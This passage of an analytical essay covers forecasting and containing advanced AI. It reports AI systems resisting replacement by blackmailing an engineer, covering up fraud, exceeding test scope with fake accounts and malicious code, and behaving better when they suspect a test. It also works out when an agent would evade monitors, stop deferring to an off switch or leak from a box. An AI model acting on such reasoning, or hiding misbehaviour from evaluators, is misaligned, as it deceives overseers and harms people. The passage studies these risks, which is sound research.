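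*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the prisoner's dilemma, ten times in each condition. All except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time in the ordinary version. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of attempts, and went back to defecting at higher scores.

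The models cited their own payoff as an important consideration in nearly all their written reasoning, so different goals probably don't explain the split. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, while other models treated the score as the probability that both players would make the same choice.

Telling a model to be rational may not make its choices easier to predict either. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* covers over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models and reports that different model families responded in opposite ways to the same "rationality" instructions. It also reports that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched theirs as with a copy of themselves.

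### Matching pennies

In some games, an agent does best by making its choice unpredictable. For example, suppose an agent and its opponent each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. The agent wins $1 from its opponent if the pennies match and loses $1 if they differ.

If the agent always plays heads, an opponent who knows this will play tails and win every time. If it plays heads 60% of the time, the opponent can play tails every time and win an average of 20 cents per round. The agent can be sure that no opponent has an advantage only if it chooses each side with probability 1/2. Game theorists call a plan that assigns probabilities to the options a mixed strategy.

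A person can't predict a superintelligent agent's move in chess because the person can't work out the best one. In matching pennies, even a forecaster as capable as the agent couldn't predict its next choice, although anyone can work out the best strategy.

The forecaster can still predict how often the agent will make each choice, though the answer may be surprising. Suppose the agent wins $3 when both pennies show heads and $1 when both show tails, and still loses $1 when they differ. Heads looks more attractive, but a capable opponent will avoid it. If the agent plays heads with probability *q*, it earns on average

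3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1 if the opponent plays heads

(1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q* if the opponent plays tails

The agent's guaranteed average is highest when these are equal, at *q* = 1/3. It therefore plays heads a third of the time and earns about 33 cents per round whatever the opponent does. The best a forecaster could do is always predict tails, which would be right two-thirds of the time.

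Against a weaker opponent, the agent may become easier to predict. In the original game, suppose a person plays heads 60% of the time without realizing it. An agent that notices will play heads every round and win an average of 20 cents a round. A forecaster who has noticed the same habit can predict this, but must keep the forecast secret from the person, who would otherwise switch to tails.

### Games solved by dominance

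An opponent doesn't always make an agent unpredictable. In the following game, the first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is its opponent's:

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays up | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Agent plays down | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Neither of the agent's options dominates the other, since up is better against left and down is better against right. But the opponent gets 2 from left and 1 from right whatever the agent does. If the agent knows that its opponent understands the game and chooses independently, it can rule out right and play up. We can still predict up if the agent is less sure of its opponent, as long as it thinks the chance of right is below 50%.

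Other games take many more steps to solve. Suppose 100 players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Two-thirds of the average can't be above 67, so nobody has a good reason to choose a higher number. If everyone realizes this, nobody has a good reason to choose more than 44 either, and repeating the argument eventually leaves only 0. A superintelligent agent playing against 99 people could follow every step, but it would choose about 20 if it expected the average to be 30. It would choose 0 only if it expected the other players to follow the argument to the end too.

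### When the forecast changes the payoffs

An agent loses at matching pennies if its opponent can predict it, but it gains by being predictable in a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The agent is stranded in the desert and values avoiding death at $1,000,000. A driver offers it a ride to the city if it promises to pay, say, $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise, but is good at judging whether people will keep it, and leaves behind anyone who won't. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares the driver to the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

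Suppose the driver judges correctly 99% of the time. An agent that would pay loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, compared with 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for an agent that wouldn't. But once the agent is in the city, the rescue has already happened, and paying can neither cause it nor provide further evidence of it, so standard causal and evidential decision theory both recommend keeping the money. A driver who predicts this leaves the agent in the desert. Functional decision theory recommends paying.

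A causal agent would do better if it could commit to paying before getting into the car, for example by signing an enforceable contract. The driver's forecast gives it a reason to make that commitment, and the forecast that it will keep the money is then wrong. If the driver leaves an agent behind because it seems unlikely to pay, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

The agent gets the ride because the driver believes it will pay, so it would do even better if it could fool the driver and keep the $1,000. Suppose the driver always recognizes agents that will pay and catches a share *d* of those that won't. Being an agent that pays is better if *d* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means the driver must catch more than one in a thousand. If the ride were worth only $2,000 to the agent, the driver would have to catch more than half, which a person might not manage against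 a superintelligent agent.

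## Forecasting behavior from tests with few options

Developers can't watch an AI system in every situation it will meet, so they often build a situation with very few options and record which one the system takes. Suppose an AI system that manages a company's email learns that an engineer is about to replace it. The tester gives it only two options, threatening the engineer or accepting the replacement. If it threatens the engineer and is competent enough to choose what it prefers, it ranks the threat above acceptance, given what it believes about the situation. The tester learns nothing about how it would rank an appeal to the engineer's manager, because that wasn't an option.

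Suppose a system values making a threat at 6, quietly accepting at 0 and appealing to a manager at 8. In a test that offers only the first two options, it makes the threat. In a real company with a manager who answers email, it would appeal instead, so a forecaster who used the test to predict a threat would be wrong. The test supports only the prediction that the system won't quietly accept.

The forecaster would have learned more if the system had accepted the replacement instead of making the threat. By property alpha, an agent that rejects one option for another on a short menu won't choose the rejected option from a longer menu that contains both. So the system wouldn't make the threat in the real company either, provided its goal and beliefs were the same there. A reassuring result thus carries over to longer menus better than an alarming one.

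Similar reasoning applies to rates. Suppose the system makes the threat in 80% of test runs, because its goal or beliefs vary from run to run. If it would pick the threat from a longer menu in a given run, it would also pick it from the short one. Adding options can therefore lower the rate, even to zero, but can't raise it. The rate in the test is an upper limit, which is useful at 1% but nearly useless at 80%. Even a low limit covers only the threat that the tester offered, not variants such as an anonymous threat.

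### The blackmail scenario

The best-known forced choice of this kind comes from Anthropic. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's description of an early version, in which Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that it would soon be taken offline and replaced, and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair.

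In June 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a larger study of 16 models that found the problem in other companies' models too. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes the experiments as stress tests in simulated companies. Under enough pressure, leading models chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or to stay in operation. The scenarios closed off other ways to do either.

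An obvious objection is that the setup forced the result. The affair is irrelevant to the model's work and has no apparent use except as leverage. A model trained on many stories might infer that it is supposed to use the affair that way. On this view, the experiment measures how well a model recognizes what a scenario suggests it should do.

The reply is that the model could still have done nothing and been replaced, even with no harmless way to avoid replacement. A model that ranked blackmail below replacement would have done that. I think each side is right about a different forecast. The scenario is a poor basis for estimating how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, where they have many other options. But a single case of blackmail is enough to refute the exclusion forecast that these models would never blackmail anyone.

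It is harder to tell why a model chose blackmail. A tester can look for the reason by changing one email at a time. If the threats to the engineer continue when nobody plans to replace the model, a wish to stay in operation can't be the whole explanation. If the threats stop, that explanation becomes more plausible, although the email about replacing the model may also have been part of the hint.

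Another difficulty is deciding which answer is good. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) points out that Lynch and colleagues tested whether agents would harm company representatives who were defending legitimate interests. The paper instead tests agents when the company's interest conflicts with the law, and its subtitle reports that the agents "explicitly cover up fraud and violent crime". It also discusses a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Two of that study's test environments check whether a model will secretly report evidence of illegal activity to the Chinese or US authorities but, according to the paper, the study doesn't specify what the model should do in them.

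Suppose one model wants to serve the company and another wants to avoid harming people. Neither would blackmail an engineer who is carrying out the company's decision, but if the company were hiding a fraud, the first model would help hide it and the second would not. A model can therefore pass the blackmail test for a reason that makes it fail the fraud test.

### When the model suspects a test

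A tester may write down two options, "blackmail" and "accept", but a model that suspects a test faces a different choice because it is unsure what blackmail would lead to. Blackmail might keep the model in operation if the situation is real, but will probably lead the developers to retrain or withhold the model if it is a test.

Suppose the model gains *G* from a harmful action if the situation is real and loses *C* if it is a test, compared with behaving well. If it thinks the probability of a test is *t*, it takes the harmful action when

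(1 − *t*) × *G* > *t* × *C*

which means when *t* is below *G* / (*G* + *C*). With *G* = 10 and *C* = 40, the limit is 20%. A model that puts the chance of a test at 30% behaves well, and the tester records a reassuring result. The same model takes the harmful action at work, where it puts the chance at 5%. The ceiling from the forced choice no longer holds because the model's beliefs have changed. A scenario with suspiciously few options may itself be what makes the model think of a test.

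In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

The figure doesn't measure *t*, because a model can consider the possibility and give it 1% or 99%. It also doesn't show whether the suspicion changed what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness of being tested from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Tests of a perfectly invariant model would be reliable even if it always suspected it was being tested.

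Anthropic has some evidence about invariance. It used tools that read a model's internal states, then had a judge score each transcript from its automated audits on a scale of 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema objects, the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the choices.

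That estimate matters a lot for a forecast. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 test runs, the model suspects a test in 960 and never misbehaves in them, but it misbehaves twice in the other 40. The overall rate is 0.2%, but the rate without suspicion is 5%. The second rate is the better forecast for work in which the model suspects nothing, though it is very uncertain because it comes from only 40 runs. A model that misbehaved 7% of the time when unsuspecting would still have about a one in twenty chance of not misbehaving in any of 40 such runs.

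Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

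AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a belief that the targets were simulated does not excuse these attacks. They found similar results in models from other developers.

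Expected utility theory treats an agent's beliefs as an input to its choice. But if a model concludes that the people are simulated because that conclusion permits the attack, a forecaster can't assume it will behave well just because the situation is obviously real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behavior in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right to me. Good behavior from a model that suspects a test deserves more doubt, because a model with bad goals also has a reason to behave well then.

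Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests, and XenoSpectrum describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations fit the test results, but the improvement should last outside tests if it came from training and may disappear if it came from awareness.

### A forecast that rests on limited capability

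Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a forecast about the company's own models, arguing that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July 15. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the argument covers eight ways a model could cause such harm, including sabotaging safety research, copying itself to outside computers and undermining decisions within governments.

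According to the summary, the most important claim is that models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If so, Anthropic can treat the lack of evidence of hidden misalignment as evidence that there is none. For harm that a model would cause only in particular circumstances, the report also argues that the model would have to get many things right, and that current models are not capable enough to do so.

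METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

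A person can make this forecast without knowing what the models want. It holds for every agent below some level of capability, unlike a fixed choice, which holds for every agent above some level. The forecast will therefore stop holding if models keep improving.

A forecast from tests with few options may soon become outdated, because a moderate improvement at each step of a plan can make the whole plan much more likely to succeed. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps, all of which must succeed. If a model has a 50% chance at each step, the plan works 1.6% of the time. At 80% per step it works 26% of the time, about 17 times as often, and at 95% it works about 74% of the time.

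The evidence gets weaker at the same time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and a misaligned model would avoid leaving any evidence 10% of the time. After a search finds nothing, the chance of misalignment falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.4%

If a more capable model could avoid leaving evidence 80% of the time, the same clean record would reduce the chance only to about 17%. Limited capability supports both the claim that a model couldn't carry out a harmful plan and the claim that developers would have noticed its bad goals. Both claims get weaker as capability grows, so developers can't rely on one when the other fails. Anthropic itself lists related limits, including that models may be better at acting covertly than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

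METR's earlier reviews relied on limits of this kind. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. Reviewing a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. This evidence is sensible, but it comes after release, so it can't support the decision to release.

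The limits are also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still judged the model likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model focused on poorly chosen measures of success.

By November the evidence about AI research was less reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, but still tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos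 5.2 is low. This evidence suggests that nobody should apply the October forecast to a later model without checking it again, though it doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

The forecast also depends on the list of eight pathways being complete. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's case that the list is sufficient is that it tried its best to think of others. A more capable model might still find a ninth pathway.

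### What each kind of forecast needs, and how to score it

METR's forecast is an outcome prediction. Anthropic supports the same prediction with exclusion forecasts about the eight pathways. The different kinds of forecast can fail separately, because they need different things to be true:

| Forecast | What has to be true | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | No unlisted option is better, and the forecaster knows the agent's goal and decision theory well enough to identify the best listed one | Compare the stated probability with what the agent did |
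| Outcome | The agent wants the result and is capable of getting it, or no available action would prevent it | Agree on the result and a date, then check |
| Exclusion | The agent always has something better to do, or can't take the excluded option | Count violations, including hidden ones |

Only the action prediction requires the list of options to be complete in the relevant sense. A forecaster can make an exclusion forecast from a partial list or, under the conditions that Bellot and colleagues set out, from a record of past behavior.

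Predictions about actions are the easiest to score. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 90% chance that a model will report an error scores 0.01 if it does and 0.81 if it doesn't. A few dozen varied tests are usually enough to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

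Exclusion forecasts about rare behavior take far longer to test. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a violation at 0.1% per run and another at 1%. The first expects no violations in 100 runs with probability 90%, and the second with probability 37%, so a clean record favors the first by only about 2.5 to 1. Over 1,000 runs the probabilities are 37% and 0.004%, so a clean record would be decisive. But nobody can run a thousand trials of a catastrophe, and if the same two figures were chances of catastrophe per year, a year without one would favor the lower figure by only about 1.01 to 1.

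A forecast of "low" risk can't be scored well, because it doesn't include a number. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra also writes that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

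Some of the claims behind the forecast are easier to check. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, and that its monitors would catch at least one. If monitors catch each attempt with probability 30%, and the attempts are independent, they will catch at least one of ten about 97% of the time. If all ten exploit the same blind spot, the chance stays near 30%. Testers could partly test the claim by planting different kinds of attempts and counting how many the monitors catch. But they can plant only the kinds they have thought of, and AISI finds that several of the properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening.

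## Containing an advanced AI by limiting its options

Developers who can't forecast what an advanced AI would do with many options could give it only a few. A superintelligent agent that can only press one of two buttons can't email anyone or copy itself, and people can thoroughly study what each button does. If neither button can do much harm, safety doesn't depend on predicting which one the agent will press. But an agent with so few options may not do much good either. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, point out that the most secure method of containment could make the AI useless. One compromise they mention is to let it answer only yes-or-no questions.

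### What a predictable answer is worth

Information theory gives a measure of what such an answer is worth. If a forecaster thinks the answer will be "yes" with probability *p*, it gives them on average

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, about 0.47 bits when it is 90% and 0.08 bits when it is 99%. A forecaster who can predict every answer with certainty learns nothing from any of them and has no reason to run the AI.

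These figures are averages. When the forecaster is 90% sure of a "yes", a "yes" gives only 0.15 bits and a "no" gives 3.3, so most of the information comes from the rare times the forecaster is wrong. Bits also don't measure importance, since even the answer to whether a new drug is deadly gives at most one bit on average.

People can predict a property of an AI's answer even when they can't predict its content. Suppose someone asks an AI for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is a certain 600-digit number. They can't predict the digits, but they can multiply the two numbers and discard any answer that fails. They can then be sure that every answer they use is correct, even if the AI would have preferred to mislead them. Few questions have a test like this, and there is no similar way to check which of two economic policies is better.

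### An oracle that outputs only proofs

A simple program can check a mathematical proof, even a long and surprising one. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* proposes using this property to get work out of an AI with bad goals. The AI would be an oracle, a system that only answers questions, with very few ways to affect the outside world. It would solve mathematically specified problems and have to convince a verifier that its solutions were correct.

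In the strictest design, people choose a theorem and the AI submits a proof in a formal language. A checker outputs 1 if every step is valid and 0 otherwise, and nobody reads the proof. Arbital's estimate of a one-in-three chance that an AI would be uncontainable excludes proof-writing systems, an exemption meant for oracles of about this complexity.

If the checker has no bugs and the axioms are sound, people can trust a 1 whatever the AI's goals are, because those goals can't make a false statement provable. A 0 is less informative because the theorem may be unprovable or too hard, or the AI may have withheld a proof. An AI asked to prove forty provable theorems could still choose which ones to prove, which gives it over a trillion possible patterns of ones and zeros. Asking fewer questions reduces the number of possible patterns.

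A common objection is that such an oracle would be safe but useless, since researchers seldom know exactly which theorem they need, and finding out is most of the work. A result from 2026 counts against the strong version of this objection. On October 26, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow (2026) writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis and lost that support, so even a one-bit answer from the oracle would have been useful. A researcher who had given the refutation a 5% chance would have learned 4.3 bits of information from that answer.

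Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions. According to the conjecture, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix.

But people read these proofs. Researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, which would have been much harder if they had seen only a 1. Reading the proofs gives up some of the strict design's safety, because the checker guarantees only that a proof is valid, and a theorem can have many valid proofs. If the AI can choose among 1,000 of them, its choice can carry about 10 bits unrelated to whether the theorem is true.

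A proof checker can't guarantee that people asked for the right theorem. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warns that a mistake in translating a statement into formal language can lead the checker to certify the wrong theorem. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but forgets to specify that the two numbers must be prime. The AI can then submit a trivial proof, and the checker will accept it.

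### A boxed agent that plans for one episode

People want an advanced AI to do much more than prove theorems. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, an agent that could write text on any subject. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the agent's text, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps.

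The agent tries to maximize only its reward for the current episode. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each worth up to 1, and the operator leaves after the sixth. The agent has earned at most 6, and nothing that happens outside afterwards can add to that. It therefore has no reason to seek power in the outside world, even if it knows how to get it. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to the thesis that agents with almost any goal will tend to pursue power. A forecaster could rule out power-seeking without being able to predict what the agent will write.

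However, the agent has to learn how its world works, and it could get this wrong. It might believe that its reward is the number the operator enters, or that it is the number in the computer's memory, which somebody could change later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit everything the agent has seen. As with the medical AI's two world models, the two beliefs would lead to different actions in a situation that hasn't come up yet. An agent that believes its reward is the number in memory would have a reason to care what happens after the door opens.

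Cohen and colleagues propose making the agent favor world models that need little memory to predict an episode. A model that uses *ℓ* memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^*ℓ*, where β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. They hope that a model that tracks the outside world during an episode needs more memory than one that tracks only the room.

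They prove that if the true description of the world is among the models the agent considers, the agent will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions. Their safety theorem also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model with a dangerous belief about rewards needs more memory than the true one. Under both assumptions, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1 as the penalty on memory becomes more severe.

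The theorem covers only how the agent eventually behaves, which is a serious limitation. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Nobody could run the agent as described either, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it.

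The argument also depends on the box containing the agent. Cohen and colleagues designed a room that blocks every known way for information to leave. The circuits that picked up signals from nearby computers show that engineers can overlook even known physics, and a strongly uncontainable agent might use physics that nobody knows. This agent would have a motive to use a leak only if doing so could affect its reward before the episode ended. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

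Even if the box holds, the operator eventually leaves with an answer. The agent earns its reward by convincing the operator, whether or not the answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest using the next episode to ask for the best argument against the answer. They don't consider such deception dangerous, because people can find mistakes and try again. This is reasonable for a proposal that people can test on a small scale, but less reassuring for one that could do great damage the first time anybody uses it.

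They take blackmail more seriously. The agent might threaten the operator with harm outside the box unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no reason to call the harm off, since it doesn't care about the outside world. They answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent any threatened harm by doing nothing after leaving. The safety of the box therefore depends partly on what the operator does.

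### Removing the goal

The boxed agent is safe because its goal gives it no use for the outside world, not just because it has few options. Results from Anthropic's weakened sandbox also suggest that motives matter, since Claude Mythos 5.2 used the gaps far less often than Mythos 5 despite being better at finding them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, go further by proposing an AI that pursues no goals in the world.

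The proposed Scientist AI would have two parts. One would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Scientists could use it for research, including on how to build safer and more capable AI. It could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent by estimating the probability that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is above some limit.

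Bengio and colleagues argue that the Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation would bring the system closer to it. This resembles a fixed choice, since every sufficiently capable system of this kind should give nearly the same probability when given the same data, assumptions and question. A forecaster can therefore predict that the system's answer will be close to the correct probability without knowing what that probability is.

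A prediction can influence what it predicts, though. If an AI announces that a candidate has a 90% chance of winning, it may discourage the other side from voting. An AI with a hidden preference could exploit this. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the AI what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything. The AI can't make a different answer about that world more accurate by influencing the real election. But the answer may be wrong about the real world, where people do hear the prediction.

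The proposal is still a research plan, and it has to prevent goals from emerging during training. A good predictor can also become part of an agent. If a user asks how likely each of a thousand plans is to make money and then automatically carries out the best one, the combined system has the goal of making money.

Another problem with using the Scientist AI as a guardrail is that small risks add up. Suppose the guardrail allows up to a 0.1% chance of harm per action, and an agent takes 1,000 actions that each carry exactly that risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The guardrail would need to judge whole plans or track the cumulative risk.

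### Undecidability and finite machines

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no program can reliably decide which AI systems are harmful. They rely on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no general method can do this for every program and input.

Suppose a harm checker always gave the right answer. Someone could take any program *T* and write a new program that runs *T* in isolation and then does something harmful if *T* finishes. The new program causes harm exactly when *T* finishes, so the checker would also solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no such checker exists. To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input.

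Turing's proof is about machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with 10 bits of memory can be in only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If it runs for 1,024 steps on a fixed input without finishing, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same loop forever. Running any program on this computer for 1,024 steps would therefore show whether it finishes.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that finite memory removes the proof of impossibility but doubt that this helps much in practice. A single megabit of memory allows 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ states, while they consider about 2⁸⁰ manageable. A computer that checked a billion billion states per second would need two weeks for 2⁸⁰ and could not in practice check all the states of the megabit.

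Developers don't need to judge every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the existential risk research center CSER, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anybody can predict what that program does. The response adds that engineers could design even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) proves that no general procedure can verify that an agent always follows a set of rules, but allows that people might prove this for a particular agent. They would have to prove it again after every change to the agent's code.

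Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment more strictly than safety requires. Their control program has to stop an AI if it would do harm and let it run if it wouldn't. A more cautious program could stop everything it can't prove harmless. Suppose an AI could produce 1,000 outputs, 10 of them harmful, and the cautious program can prove 600 harmless. It would block the other 400, including 390 harmless ones, but would never let a harmful one through.

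Jilk describes a filter that checks each proposed output and replaces a forbidden one with an acceptable default, and so do Melo and colleagues. Jilk notes that such a filter can stay the same while the agent behind it learns and changes. However, the filter can't judge an output until the AI finishes producing it, and an agent that runs in a loop might never finish. Melo and colleagues propose stopping the agent after a fixed number of steps.

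Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions with a small error rate may be possible. They doubt that methods for verifying restricted programs could help with a superintelligence, because people would want it to work on problems such as epidemics and poverty, which are too complicated for such programs. This objection concerns how much usefulness people would have to give up, which computability theory doesn't settle.

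Deciding what the filter should forbid is a bigger obstacle. Jilk argues that rules about actions can't guarantee good results in the physical world, because neither people nor the agent can work out all the consequences. Printing a paragraph of advice is an easily described action, but its effects depend on who reads the advice and what they do next.

### The off-switch game

People could watch the AI and switch it off when necessary, instead of relying on a filter. An agent with an ordinary goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would leave its off switch alone.

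In their game, the agent has a plan and three options. It can act without giving anyone a chance to stop it, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide. The agent wants whatever the person wants but doesn't know how good the plan is by that standard.

Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the person, and switching off is worth 0. Acting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average. A person with perfect judgment would allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so deferring to them is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, deferring is worth

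0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 8 = 4.1

The agent still prefers to defer. An agent that knows how good the plan is may not:

| Agent's belief about the plan | Act | Switch off | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4.1 |
| Certainly worth +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Certainly worth −8 | −8 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

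Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the plan might be either good or bad. This is because the person's decision gives the agent information, and free information can't make a rational agent worse off. Deferring to someone who decides at random doesn't help; in the example, it would be worth only 0.5, less than the 1 from acting.

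With a judge who errs 10% of the time, the agent defers if its probability that the plan is good is between about 8% and 88%. A more capable agent understands people's wishes better, so its probability will often fall outside this range, and it will then stop deferring. If the judge erred only 1% of the time, the agent would defer up to a probability of about 99%. To keep the agent deferring, people would therefore have to judge more accurately as it became more certain.

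Sometimes it is fine for an agent to stop deferring to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But an agent that is confident and wrong is dangerous, because it would ignore the person who could correct it.

The agent may also stop deferring if it has another source of information. If it could disable the switch, find out for itself whether the plan was good and then decide, it would average 5, compared with 4.1 from deferring to a fallible judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where the agent can get its information as well as on how uncertain it is.

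The game also depends on the agent's goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists as a premise that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which isn't true of the paperclip agent. When somebody reaches for the switch, the agent learns what that person wants but nothing about how to get more paperclips. The forecaster's uncertainty about the agent's goal doesn't help either, because the agent itself has to be uncertain.

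Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot would defer so often as to be too inefficient to be useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. An agent with fewer options may therefore lose less usefulness when it is built to accept correction.

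Thornley's proposed design doesn't need uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* describes it as an agent with incomplete preferences that is neutral about how long it runs, which would remove the usual reason to resist shutdown.

### Blocking an option and adding a better one

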